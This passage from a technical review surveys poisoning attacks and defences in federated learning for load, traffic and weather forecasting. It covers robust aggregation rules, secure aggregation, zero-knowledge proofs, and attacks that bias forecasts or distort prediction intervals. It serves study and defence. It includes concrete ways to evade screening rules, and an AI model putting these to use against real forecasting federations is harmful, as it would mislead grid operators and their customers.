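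The researchers then designed an attack on their own rule. The attacker relabels one type of disturbance as another and generates artificial recordings to stand in for the honest nodes' data. It trains its model to have the same length as an honestly trained one. The attacker then doesn't need to multiply the model, so the server has no outlying length to detect.

With two of the ten nodes compromised and six nodes taking part in each round, the global model under the new rule misclassified 77 percent of the targeted recordings as the attacker intended, averaged over 100 rounds. The same attack achieved 20 percent against the trimmed mean. The new rule judges each model by a single number, which is easy to imitate, whereas the trimmed mean is computed separately for each of the network's 66,565 parameters. The new rule also keeps only four of the six models, so a malicious model that gets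 through has a quarter of the weight instead of a sixth.

The trimmed mean is vulnerable to attacks that keep each parameter close to the range of ordinary values. Zhang and Sikdar adapted an older attack of this kind. With three compromised nodes, it made the model misclassify 88 percent of the targeted recordings under the trimmed mean and 81 percent under the new rule. With two compromised nodes and six nodes per round, it failed against both. The new attack failed when only one node was compromised. Zhang and Sikdar report no comparison with plain averaging, so we can't tell how much protection either rule added.

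In forecasting, an attacker might not need to deliberately match the length of an honest client's parameter vector. A client that wants all forecasts to be slightly too low can change only the constants in the last layer, which are a tiny part of the vector, so the vector's length would be about the same as an honest client's.

### Judging clients by their forecasts

LOGSAFE, which first circulated under the name FLORAL, compares what the clients' models forecast. It uses signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a signal behaves over time, such as "traffic stays below 500 vehicles for the next ten hours". In each round, the server takes the following steps:

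1. It runs every client's model on a clean dataset of its own and collects the forecasts.
2. For each model, it finds the tightest statements of a given form that hold for all the forecasts. In the experiments, these are an upper and a lower limit for each future hour.
3. It groups clients with similar limits, using a clustering method that doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance.
4. It averages the limits within each group and takes the median across the groups. The result is a global range for each hour.
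5. It scores each client by the share of forecast steps that fall inside the global range, and averages this score over all the rounds in which the client has taken part.
6. It excludes every client whose score is below a fraction γ of the best score, and averages the remaining models.

If a 24-hour forecast is outside the global range for six of those hours, its score is 18/24, or 0.75. The median in step 4 counts each group once, so a group of three factories has as much weight as a group of 50 households. This protects unusual honest clients better than a median over individual clients would.

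The same feature could help attackers. If the honest clients form three groups, eight attackers who split into four distinct pairs would have more groups than the honest clients at this step. Nguyen and colleagues do not test such an attack.

The experiments split two datasets among simulated clients. They divide mobile traffic from three base stations in Barcelona, which Perifanis and colleagues also used in *Federated Learning for 5G Base Station Traffic Forecasting*, among 30 clients, and hourly highway traffic from 15 American states among 100. On the highway data, a recurrent network forecasts the next 24 hours from the previous five days. Training lasts 20 rounds, and half of the clients usually take part in each round.

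The researchers compare LOGSAFE with seven existing defences:

- Krum, together with Multi-Krum.
- RFA, which uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.
- ARAGG, which averages small groups of updates before it applies a robust rule.
- FoolsGold.
- FLAME, which clusters updates, limits their size and adds noise.
- RLR, which adjusts the learning rate for each parameter according to how many clients agree on the direction.
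- FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from earlier ones.

In the untargeted attack, malicious clients send random numbers. In the targeted attacks, they train on data in which some target values have been moved to the opposite extreme. In three of these attacks, they also alter the resulting update. The table gives the mean squared error on the highway data.

| Attack | LOGSAFE | Best other method |
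|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, all clients take part | 0.0021 | 0.0027 (RFA) |
| Random numbers, half take part | 0.0011 | 0.0052 (RFA) |
| False targets | 0.0014 | 0.0126 (RFA) |
| False targets, model kept close to the global one | 0.0014 | 0.0135 (RFA) |
| False targets, update scaled within limits | 0.0012 | 0.0049 (Krum) |
| False targets, update scaled to replace the global model | 0.0014 | 0.0124 (RFA) |

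Nguyen and colleagues claim that LOGSAFE's squared error is 93.27 percent below that of the second-best method in the best case, but the largest gap in their results table is about 90 percent, in the fourth row. When half of the clients were malicious, LOGSAFE still had the lowest error, at 0.0019 compared with 0.0065 for Krum.

On the base station data, the advantage was much smaller. It was largest, at 22 percent, when malicious clients sent random numbers and half of the clients took part. Those results are unreliable because six of the eight other rules, counting Krum and Multi-Krum separately, have the same squared and absolute errors, to four decimal places, under random numbers as under false targets. Two such different attacks are very unlikely to produce identical errors, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong.

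The settings put one competitor, RLR, at a disadvantage. RLR's threshold depends on the number of attackers. With 50 clients per round and a fifth of them malicious, the recommended range is 11 to 40. The researchers set it to 1 because they assumed that each round has only one malicious client, which contradicts the rest of their experiments.

### Clean data and a common range

LOGSAFE needs clean data on the server, but none of the seven methods it is compared with uses any. The comparison therefore does not separate the benefit of the clean data from that of the temporal logic. It also omits FLTrust, which relies on server data too.

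The clean data that Nguyen and colleagues describe as unlabelled does have labels, because in forecasting the later values of a series serve as labels for the earlier ones. A server with a clean load curve could therefore measure each client's forecast error and reject the clients with the largest errors, without any logical rules. The experiments omit this obvious alternative, so it is unclear how much the extracted limits improve on it.

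An electricity supplier could probably find suitable data in public collections. But public household data might not cover a factory, and the researchers report no test with server data that differ from the clients'. A curious server could also use clean data resembling the clients' as the auxiliary dataset it needs for the TS-Inverse attack, so participants would have to trust the server more to gain protection from one another.

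Honest clients must also agree on the range of their forecasts, but not on their parameters. This is a weaker requirement, because models with very different parameters can return similar forecasts. The two datasets make it fairly easy to meet. In one, 30 clients share the records of three base stations, and in the other, 100 clients share those of 15 states, so nearly every honest client has others with similar data. An isolated client, like the factory in the earlier example, might not.

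The parameter γ sets how strictly the server treats an isolated client. The researchers set it to 0.2 for the highway data and 0.5 for the base stations. With γ = 0.2 and a best score of 1, the server would exclude a client only if it left the global range in at least 20 of 24 hours. The researchers normalise the scores first, which may make the limit stricter. They recommend a γ between the estimated share of malicious clients and 0.5, so the server again needs an estimate of the number of attackers.

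A lenient limit avoids flagging unusual clients, but it also misses subtle attackers. Attacks that use random models or targets at the opposite extreme produce conspicuous forecasts, whereas a client that lowered every evening forecast by 3 percent would nearly always stay within the allowed range. LOGSAFE can also check richer statements, such as that a rise in one variable must follow a rise in another, but its experiments use only upper and lower limits.

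The researchers tested attackers who know the defence and train their models to stay within the range. With 30 percent malicious clients, the error rose from 0.0011 to 0.0023, and with 50 percent from 0.0019 to 0.0026. They argue that an attacker who stays within the range must behave much like an honest client and so does little harm. That holds if the attacker wants to make the forecasts as bad as possible, but not if the attacker is an electricity trader who profits from a small error in a known direction.

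### Comparing a client with its own past

The factory's 0.90 looks suspicious next to the households' values, but not next to the 0.88 it sent in the previous round. A server could therefore tolerate permanent differences between clients by comparing each client's value with that client's earlier values.

FLANDERS, which Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, propose, works in this way. The server arranges the clients' parameters from one round in a matrix $\Theta_t$, with one column per client, and fits a matrix autoregression to earlier rounds:

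$$\Theta_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}B + E_t .$$

A describes how the parameters influence one another, B describes how the clients influence one another, and $E_t$ is the error. The server predicts each client's next model, measures the distance between the prediction and the actual model, and keeps the k clients with the smallest distances. It uses only 500 randomly chosen parameters to save computing time. The method assumes that honest training progresses smoothly and that poisoned updates are harder to predict.

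Gabrielli and colleagues tested FLANDERS only on image classification, although the defence is itself a forecasting method. With 80 of 100 clients malicious, models trained with plain averaging classified between 11 and 21 percent of handwritten digits correctly, and FLANDERS raised this to between 75 and 84 percent. The Krum family and the median can't be expected to work when most clients are malicious.

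The FLANDERS paper states that the method does not need to know the number of attackers, but its tests appear to use that number. In every reported result, precision (the share of flagged clients that are malicious) equals recall (the share of malicious clients that the server flags). This happens only if the server flags exactly as many clients as are malicious. When 20 percent of clients were malicious, one of the four attacks reduced both figures to 13 percent on the digits, worse than flagging clients at random.

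An attacker who knows which 500 parameters the server checks can also evade FLANDERS by sending values close to the predicted ones. In a test of this attack, accuracy on the digits was 65 percent with FLANDERS and 78 percent with plain averaging, because FLANDERS kept the attackers and removed honest clients. When the attacker had to guess the parameters, accuracy was about the same with FLANDERS as with plain averaging.

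FLAegis also uses time-series methods, but it compares clients with one another within a round rather than with their own history. The server reads each client's list of weights as a series, replaces the numbers with 45 symbols, and measures how similar the clients' symbol sequences are. If the clients fall into more than one cluster, it divides them into two groups, discards the smaller one, and combines the rest with another robust rule. In the factory example, the factory would be the smaller group, so its update would be discarded. Mármol Campos and colleagues tested FLAegis on handwritten characters held by 50 clients, not on forecasting.

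The closest evidence for forecasting comes from FLDetector, the history-based method that LOGSAFE was compared with in experiments. On the highway data, FLDetector was the second-best method when 5 percent of the clients were malicious, with a squared error of 0.0026. Its error rose to 0.093 at 10 percent and 9.46 at 50 percent. FLANDERS might do better, but nobody seems to have tested this.

FLANDERS is likely to have difficulty with real load or weather data for two reasons. In the simulations, each client's data stay the same throughout training, whereas a real household's load can change suddenly for a legitimate reason, such as installing a heat pump. Also, a client that has lowered its targets by 2 K since the first round has a consistent history, so its updates would not stand out. FLANDERS is therefore better suited to detecting clients that turn malicious during training, provided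 they take part often enough to have a recent history. With thousands of meters and a small random selection in each round, most clients would not.

### Several models instead of one

All these defences are meant to protect a single global model, but in the factory example no single value suits everyone. In clustered federated learning, the server trains a separate model for each group of similar clients. The factory would keep its value of 0.90. The households would be grouped with the attacker who copies one of them, and their average would be 0.115, close to the honest households' 0.12.

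LOGSAFE uses clusters only to determine the common range and combines the accepted clients into one model. Training a separate model for each cluster would remove much of the conflict between tolerating unusual clients and maintaining security, because a robust rule could be stricter within a group of similar clients. For example, a false value of 0.30 would stand out among households but not in a network that includes a factory.

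The drawback of grouping clients is that each group has fewer members. Ten attackers among 100 clients are a small minority, but if they all imitate mountain weather stations and that group has nine honest members, they become the majority, and no rule based on agreement can stop them. In the factory's group, a single attacker would be enough. It could send 0.90 until the server assigned it to the group, then send any other value, leaving the server with two conflicting values and no third to decide between them. A server that assigns clients by their updates lets attackers choose their group. Assigning clients by facts the server can check, such as connection type or station location, would make this harder.

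In personalised models, each client shares part of its model and keeps the rest local. Three of the LOGSAFE researchers had earlier used temporal logic with such models to keep each client's model consistent with properties inferred for that client, but not to detect attackers. Chen and Zhu likewise divide coefficients into a shared part and local deviations.

Keeping even a very small part of the model local would help against a constant bias. If each weather institute fits the constants of the last layer to its own readings and doesn't share them, a malicious institute can't pass on a bias through those constants. If it hides the bias in the shared layers, the other institutes' constants will largely correct it, because they are fitted to readings that are higher than the biased forecasts. A household could estimate such a correction from a few weeks of readings.

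This would not remove a backdoor, because the trigger is absent from the clients' own data. It also does not help a client that has just joined and has no readings of its own, because that client depends entirely on the shared model, and therefore on the server's ability to identify which other clients are honest.

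## Hiding updates from the server while still checking them

The screening methods above all read individual updates, which a curious server also needs to reconstruct private data. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Bonawitz and colleagues published the first version for federated learning in 2017, and many later protocols refine it. The term is ambiguous in energy research because Sievers and colleagues also use it for weighting clients by similarity, which requires the server to read individual updates.

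### Masks that cancel

Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. In this example, clients 1 and 2 share the mask 5, clients 1 and 3 share −2, and clients 2 and 3 share 3.

| Client | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +5 − 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | −5 + 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | +2 − 3 | 0 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

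Every model parameter needs its own mask, so each pair of clients agrees on a short seed and uses it to generate the same long list of random numbers. The clients calculate with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so a masked value is equally likely to be any number in the range, whatever the update was.

If client 2 loses its connection, the server receives 7 and 0. Their sum is 7, but the two updates add up to 5, because two masks no longer cancel. To prepare for this, the clients split their seeds into shares and distribute the shares before sending any updates. *Secure Weighted Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) describes a scheme in which a set number of clients can together reconstruct a seed, so that the server can subtract the leftover 2.

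This exposes client 2's update if its message was only late. The server knows both of client 2's shared masks, so it can calculate 5 + 5 − 3 = 7, the private update. Each client therefore adds another mask that it shares with nobody. If client 2's private mask is 6, its late message is 11, and removing the shared masks gives the server only 13, the sum of the update and the private mask. The other clients help the server recover either a client's shared masks or its private mask, but never both.

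Clients can also collude with the server. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), the standard protocol tolerates D dropouts and T colluding clients among N as long as N − D > T. With three clients, it tolerates one dropout and one colluding client. But the protocol doesn't hide what can be worked out from the sum, so a small consortium can meet this condition and still have no privacy. If client 2 drops out and client 1 tells the server its own update, the server can subtract that update (4) from the sum (5) to get client 3's.

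### Adding encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption, which wind farms can use for their joint sums, also lets a server add clients' encrypted updates. *Modular Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes schemes by the calculations they allow. The simplest schemes support addition, which is all a sum needs. Fully homomorphic encryption allows any calculation, so a server could in principle compute a median of the encrypted updates.

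Encryption differs from masking mainly in that somebody has to hold a key to decrypt the result, and the same key usually decrypts the individual updates too. If the server has the key, it can read every update. If all clients share one key, a single client that colludes with the server exposes everyone's updates. The clients can instead split the key among themselves, but then enough of them must be online to decrypt each sum.

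Homomorphically encrypted numbers also take up much more space than plain ones, and fully homomorphic encryption is too slow for small devices. Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning*, move most of this work to the server. Each client encrypts its update with an ordinary, compact cipher, encrypts only that cipher's key homomorphically, and sends both to the server. The server then converts the updates into homomorphic ciphertexts and adds them. The scheme is for federated learning in general, not specifically for forecasting.

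### Masks in a forecasting system

In *SecFD-FL*, Rashid, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of pairwise masks when clients forecast demand for electric-vehicle charging. They simulated five clients at a time, either public charging stations in Palo Alto or individual vehicles from the EV WATTS dataset. The model, a GRU with 46,860 parameters, forecasts the next hour's load. Generating the masks took 10.4 milliseconds per client per round. Masked and plain updates are both 183 kilobytes, and exchanging keys added a one-time 640 bytes. The system can't yet handle clients that drop out, and handling them would increase the overhead.

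Masks should not change the forecasts, and Rashid and colleagues state that every error measure stayed within 0.001. That is true for the charging stations, where the root mean squared error was 0.689 kWh with and without masks. For the vehicles, however, they report a mean absolute error of 1.37 kWh without masks and 1.22 kWh with them. Masks can't improve a forecast, so the two figures probably come from separate training runs. Rounding may also contribute. The masks are typically around 1,000 and the weighted parameters around 0.002, while neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1,000 are about 0.00006 apart, so the masks don't cancel exactly. Whole-number arithmetic avoids this rounding error.

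Both versions probably also look more accurate than they would be in use. The researchers split each load curve into fast and slow components before separating the training data from the test data, so later readings could influence the inputs.

To test the protection, they ran the original gradient inversion attack on one vehicle and one station. The correlation between reconstructed and real data fell from 0.689 to 0.086 for the vehicle and from 0.626 to 0.040 for the station. The test was easy to pass because the attack tried to match random noise. They didn't attack the sum, which the server sees. In their formula, a mask also depends only on the pair's seed, not on the round. If clients reused their masks, the server could subtract a client's message in one round from its message in the next and see how the client's weighted parameters had changed.

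### What the sum still reveals

If K clients each compute a gradient from B windows, the average of their gradients equals the gradient of one batch of K × B windows. Secure aggregation therefore hinders gradient inversion in the same way as a larger batch. With one window per client, 1,000 household meters would make a batch of 1,000, but five weather institutes would make a batch of only five. In either case, a recovered window would not reveal to the server's operator which client it came from.

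This protection is weaker against a server that chooses the model's parameters. The attack by Diana and colleagues separates the records within a single gradient, and the mathematics is the same whether those records came from one client or several. The attack should therefore also work on a sum of several clients' gradients, provided the first layer has enough neurons.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) points to two further weaknesses that other researchers have demonstrated. One is that a malicious server can send different models to different clients. For example, it could give all clients but one a model whose neurons never pass on a signal. Their gradients would be mostly zero, so the sum would expose the remaining client's gradient. Clients can prevent this by comparing short fingerprints of the models they received.

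The other weakness arises when the server collects sums over many rounds. Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 take part in one round and only clients 1 and 2 in the next. If the updates have barely changed, the server can subtract the second sum from the first to get approximately client 3's update. Selecting clients in fixed groups limits this leak, although a dropout breaks up the group.

Masks do not prevent membership inference, because the attack needs only the finished model. They do reduce the noise needed for differential privacy, because each client no longer has to add enough to hide its own update.

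### What the server can no longer check

A server that knows only the sum of the clients' updates can calculate their mean but not their median. It also can't run defences that examine clients individually. Krum needs the distances between models, LOGSAFE runs every client's model, and FLANDERS compares each model with its predecessors. Manzoor's load-forecasting defence clusters clients by the distances between their updates. Masked updates all look equally random, even one that a client has multiplied by nine. Hiding updates from a curious server may therefore leave a federation more exposed to malicious clients.

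Clients could compute a median using general secure multi-party computation, but *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) describes this as too resource-intensive to be practical. The paper also points out that the original protocol protects privacy but doesn't ensure that the sum is correct. If client 2 subtracts 50 instead of the agreed 5, the total becomes −33, and the server can't tell who caused it.

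### Proving that an update is short

A zero-knowledge proof lets the server verify a statement about a hidden number without learning anything else about it. In RoFL, clients prove that their updates don't exceed a maximum length. Each client first commits to every parameter w by sending

$$c = g^{w}h^{r},$$

where r is a random mask and g and h are public elements of a mathematical group in which exponents are practically impossible to calculate. The client can't change w afterwards. Multiplying the commitments of all clients gives

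$$\prod_i c_i = g^{\sum_i w_i}\,h^{\sum_i r_i},$$

which is a commitment to the sum. The protocol gives the server the sum of the masks, so it can remove the second factor. It can then find the sum of the updates, because that number lies in a small range. The attached proofs show either that each parameter is within a limit or that the squares of all parameters add up to less than B², where B is the maximum length.

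RoFL can detect false masks, but the server then has to abandon the round, so a malicious client can still delay training. Armadillo avoids this by having each client encrypt its update and distribute shares of the short encryption key among a committee of other clients. The server removes clients whose proofs fail, and the committee reveals only the sum of the remaining clients' keys. The tested committee has 512 members, which suits a network of meters but not a consortium of ten institutes.

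The table compares the costs per client and round. The figures come from different computers, so only the large differences mean much.

| | SecFD-FL | Armadillo | RoFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 46,860 | about 16,000 | about 262,000 |
| Limit on the update's length | No | Yes | Yes |
| Extra computing time for the client | 0.01 seconds | 15 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Upload | 183 KB | 660 KB | 75 MB |
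| Upload compared with a plain update | 1 × | about 10 × | 72 × |

Only SecFD-FL was tested on forecasting. RoFL's time and data requirements grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so the charging model would need roughly 28 seconds and 13 megabytes per round. On a weaker computer with two processor cores, the proof would take about 90 seconds. A charging station could probably handle this, but a slow meter network might not.

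Spot checks make RoFL faster when the limit applies to each parameter separately. The server chooses which parameters to check only after the client has committed to all of them. Checking only some parameters cut the client's computing time from 154 to 9 seconds. A round took 1,114 seconds with spot checks and 881 seconds with secure aggregation alone in a text-generation task with an LSTM, the type of model closest to a recurrent forecaster.

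Armadillo's server spends most of the time waiting for replies. In simulations with 1,000 clients, a complete aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds. The best earlier protocol with comparable guarantees needed at least 203 to 341 seconds, because it exchanges messages 9 to 13 times instead of three.

### What a length limit stops

Lycklama and colleagues tested limits on update length against backdoors in image classifiers. Without a limit, one client could plant a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100. A suitable limit prevented this, but it did not stop a client that took part in every round and targeted images that were rare in other clients' data. That client's backdoor worked half the time after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and after 500 rounds on photographs.

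The researchers think such persistence is unlikely when a server picks a few clients at random from hundreds of thousands. In a group of nine weather institutes, however, every client may take part in every round, and honest clients' data rarely contain a forecasting trigger.

A small, steady bias stays under the limit even more easily, as it does with Zhang and Sikdar's rule. If honest updates have length 1, an attacker who also lowers the last layer's constant by 0.05 raises the length only to √(1 + 0.05²), or about 1.001. RoFL's recommended limit is 1.5 times the median length, so the attacker could do this in every round.

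The same limit also restricts honest clients with unusually large updates. For the three households and the factory, with updates of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.90, the median is 0.13 and the limit is 0.195. The factory would have to shrink its update by almost four fifths.

Besides length, clients can prove that their models are close to a reference model in both direction and distance, as in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024). The server trains the reference model on its own clean data, so an isolated client like the factory might fail the test while a slightly biased model passes.

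According to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), a client could prove that it carried out a training step correctly. The proof would rule out tampering with the update but not with the data. A weather institute that had lowered all its targets by 2 K could still train on them correctly and pass the check.

### Splitting trust or splitting the clients

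A federation can also use two servers. Each client randomly splits its update into two parts and sends one to each server. Client 1 might split 4 into 9 and −5, client 2 might split 7 into 2 and 5, and client 3 might split 1 into −3 and 4. The first server's parts add up to 8 and the second's to 4, for a total of 12, which is the sum of the original updates. Neither server learns an individual update, but the two can check the updates jointly, so the clients don't need proofs that take so much computation.

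All privacy is lost if the two servers share what they have. Ma and colleagues note that one organisation often owns both servers. Lycklama and colleagues, drawing on talks with companies, report that firms have struggled to set up independent servers, even with an outside non-profit as the second operator. A grid operator and a regulator might be a more credible pair, though they would have to run the system together throughout training.

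Trusted hardware would let a single server apply any of the screening rules. The clients encrypt their updates for a protected area of the server's processor, which the operator can't read. Before sending anything, they check a signed statement from the chip identifying the program it is running. This shows that the server is using the agreed median or Krum code, but not that the clients sent honest updates. The clients must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such protected areas by observing timing or memory access.

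Another compromise is to apply secure aggregation within small groups, so that the server sees one average per group and takes the median of those averages. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server forms groups at random. With groups of ten, only about a third of the groups contain no attacker, so the median is unreliable. With groups of five, about 58 percent contain no attacker, but each client's update is then combined with only four others. Regrouping the clients every round would also give the server overlapping averages from which it could work out individual updates.

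Grouping helps with heterogeneity. If the factory shares a group with nine households that all send 0.12, the group's average is 0.198, which stands out much less than the factory's own 0.90. Grouping also makes a subtle attacker harder to spot, because a bias in one of ten updates shrinks to a tenth of its size in the group's average.

A forecasting federation could check the global model's forecasts instead of reading the updates. Each weather institute would report only its average signed error, which reveals little about its data. The server would take the median of these reports, so a few false ones would have little effect. This check would expose a constant bias even if every update stayed within the length limits, but it would not expose a backdoor or identify the institute responsible for the bias. To identify that institute, the server could retrain the model without one institute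 at a time and see when the bias disappears. However, subtracting the sum of updates without an institute from the sum with it would give the server an approximation of that institute's update.

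## Attacks on the stated uncertainty of a forecast

A model whose average signed error is near zero does not forecast too high or too low overall, but it may still misstate how far off a forecast could be. A probabilistic forecast states this uncertainty, often as quantiles. For example, the 5 and 95 percent quantiles of tomorrow's load at 18:00 form a 90 percent interval. The coverage of such intervals, which is the share of outcomes that fall inside them, should be 90 percent. Users want the narrowest intervals that have the right coverage, because an interval from zero to infinity would cover every outcome.

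An attacker can do harm by changing only a forecast's prediction interval. Suppose a grid operator forecasts demand of 1,000 MW, with a 90 percent interval from 900 to 1,100 MW, so it keeps 100 MW in reserve. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the reserve falls short in 5 percent of hours. If an attacker halves the width of the interval, the operator keeps only 50 MW, and the reserve falls short in 21 percent of hours. A company that sells reserve power would instead want to widen the interval, so that the operator buys more reserve. In both cases the central forecast stays the same, so checking its mean squared error would not detect the attack.

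### Poisoning a quantile

Models learn quantiles by minimising the pinball loss. For a quantile level τ, a forecast q and an outcome y, the loss is

$$\ell_\tau(q,y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

With τ = 0.95, an outcome 10 MW above the forecast q gives a loss of 9.5, and an outcome 10 MW below it gives a loss of 0.5. The average loss is lowest when 5 percent of outcomes exceed q.

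The pinball loss for the 0.95 quantile has a slope of −0.95 when the forecast is too low and 0.05 when it is too high, however large the miss. Making a false target more extreme therefore doesn't keep increasing its gradient, as it would with squared error. But this doesn't protect a high quantile. Suppose nine clients with equal amounts of data use FedSGD to fit one constant q, and one of them replaces its targets with an enormous value. That client's gradient pushes q up by 0.95 in every round, before scaling by the learning rate and averaging. Once q is above all the honest outcomes, the eight honest clients push it down by only 0.05 each, or 0.40 in total, so q keeps rising until it reaches the false targets.

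Attackers who hold more than 5 percent of the data can push a forecast's 95 percent quantile as high as they like. Pulling it down is much harder. If one of nine clients with equal amounts of data trains on targets that are far too low, the forecast drops only to the 94.4 percent quantile of the honest data. These limits apply only when a client falsifies its data but computes its update correctly, because a client that alters the update itself can send any gradient.

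### False inputs to a probabilistic model

Evasion, which falsifies the input to a trained model, also works against probabilistic forecasts. Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, describe their attack as the first on models that forecast a sequence of distributions. The recurrent network they attack predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the next hour, draws a random value from that distribution, and uses it as if it were a real reading to predict the following hour. Repeating the whole process many times produces a sample of possible futures.

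The attacker needs to know how a small change to the past readings would alter the average over these random futures. The solution is to write each draw as

$$y_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\,\eta_i ,$$

where $\eta_i$ is standard normal noise. With the noise held fixed, each future is an ordinary function of the input, and the attacker can follow its gradient.

In a test on hourly electricity data, the model read one week of consumption and forecast the next day. At a perturbation size of 1.0, the attack lowered the forecast for the 18th hour by at least 20 percent in 70 percent of cases. If size is defined as in the paper's stock-market experiments, this corresponds to changing each of the 168 readings by about 7.7 percent. The attack shifted the expected value, not the width of the distribution. The method accepts other statistics of the sampled futures, so an attacker could probably use it to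 change the width too.

An attacker can falsify the forecast of one series without altering that series. In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) alter a few related series, limiting both the number of series and the size of each change. One version of the attack picks the altered series at random, which makes it harder to detect. If neighbouring wind farms share a model, one farm could mislead a competitor by misreporting only its own output. The farm would need the model's gradients, which a client has if it receives the whole model.

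To judge defences, researchers first need to define how much a distribution may move. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, call a forecaster robust at a given input if any change to that input smaller than η moves the distribution for every future hour by less than ε. They measure this movement by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average shift over all quantiles. A forecast that keeps its mean but doubles in width therefore counts as changed. The distance can still be small when the tail shifts a lot. If an attack moves the top 5 percent of the distribution by 10ε and leaves the rest unchanged, the distance is only 0.5ε, although a reserve may depend on that top 5 percent.

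Yoon and colleagues also consider a false reading that arrives after the first forecast. The model should then give nearly the same forecast as before for the hours both forecasts cover. This standard is demanding for electricity load, where a surprising new reading is often genuine and should change the forecast.

Their defence, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the input many times and combines the resulting forecasts, so that a small malicious change has less effect on the result. It has a mathematical guarantee and works on an existing model without retraining, though training on noisy data can also help. The added noise presumably widens the forecast somewhat. Liu, Park and colleagues extend smoothing to several series and propose a second defence, which trains the forecaster against an attacker that keeps adapting to it. All three studies concern finished models, not federated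 training.

### Intervals from past errors

A model that states its own uncertainty may be wrong about it even without an attack. Split conformal prediction instead derives the interval from errors the model has actually made. The owner sets aside N examples that the model did not train on, the calibration data, and records the absolute error $r_j$ on each. For a 90 percent interval, the cut-off c is the error with rank $\lceil 0.9\,(N+1)\rceil$, counting from the smallest, and the interval for a new forecast $\hat y$ is

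$$[\hat y - c,\ \hat y + c].$$

With 99 calibration errors, c is the 90th smallest. If the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, then the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among the old ones. It is therefore no larger than c with at least 90 percent probability. This holds for any model, though a bad one gets wider intervals.

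In the federated version, which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2023, each client calculates its errors locally and sends a summary of their distribution. The server estimates one cut-off for all the errors and sends it back. The coverage guarantee holds only on average over the clients. If nine households and a factory each have the same number of records, and the factory's errors are always larger, the common cut-off can cover every household outcome and no factory outcome while average coverage is still 90 percent.

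### False error reports

Suppose a share f of the pooled errors is false, and let G(c) be the share of honest errors that are no larger than the cut-off c. If the attackers report errors of zero, all of their values lie below the cut-off, so the server chooses c such that

$$f + (1-f)\,G(c) = 0.9, \qquad\text{or}\qquad G(c)=\frac{0.9-f}{1-f}.$$

Coverage for honest clients falls to 88.9 percent at f = 0.1 and to 83.3 percent at f = 0.4. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the intervals shrink by 3 and 16 percent.

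If the attackers report huge errors, none of their values lies below the cut-off, and

$$G(c)=\frac{0.9}{1-f}.$$

At f = 0.05, the cut-off is the 94.7 percent quantile of the honest errors, and the intervals are 18 percent wider. At f = 0.1, the cut-off is the largest honest error. Above that, the attackers' numbers determine the cut-off, so they can make the intervals as wide as they like. The threshold is the same as for the pinball loss, because in both cases the attackers need to hold a larger share of the data than the quantile leaves above it. If an operator chooses 99 percent intervals to be safer, attackers therefore need a false share of just over 1 percent to control the width.

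### Excluding clients by their error histograms

Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, propose a defence called Rob-FCP. Each client sorts its errors into H bins and sends the server the share in each bin as a vector $v_k$. The server then gives each client the score

$$M(k)=\frac{1}{K_b-1}\sum_{k'\in N_k}\lVert v_k-v_{k'}\rVert_2 ,$$

where $K_b$ is the number of honest clients and $N_k$ contains the $K_b-1$ clients with the most similar histograms. It keeps the $K_b$ clients with the lowest scores and calculates the cut-off from their errors. The idea resembles Krum, but the server compares short histograms instead of whole models. It requires more honest than malicious clients.

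The tests used three datasets of photographs and drawings, one of tissue images, and one of EEG recordings from sleeping patients. All five are classification tasks, so the method returns a set of possible labels instead of an interval. The table shows the results for the sleep recordings, which the model sorts into six stages. Without malicious clients, coverage was 89.7 percent and the average set contained 1.35 stages. The names "narrowing" and "widening" replace the paper's names because its description of which false scores lower coverage doesn't match its definition of the sets.

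| Malicious clients | Coverage under narrowing attack: formula | Measured, no defence | Measured, Rob-FCP | Stages per set under widening attack: no defence | Rob-FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 90.0% | 5.98 | 1.36 |
| 20% | 87.5% | 87.4% | 90.1% | 5.99 | 1.36 |
| 30% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 90.0% | 6.00 | 1.36 |
| 40% | 83.3% | 83.5% | 90.1% | 6.00 | 1.37 |

Without a defense, the results matched the formula almost exactly. When just 10 percent of the clients carried out the widening attack, the sets contained nearly every stage, which made them useless. Rob-FCP removed almost all of the effect of both attacks.

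The server needs to know how many clients are honest, so Kang and colleagues also estimate that number. For every possible number z, the server takes the z clients with the lowest scores, fits a normal distribution to their histograms, and checks how well it fits those clients and how poorly it fits the rest. It chooses the z with the clearest contrast between the two groups. With this estimate, coverage on the sleep data stayed between 90.0 and 90.4 percent under all the attacks they tried.

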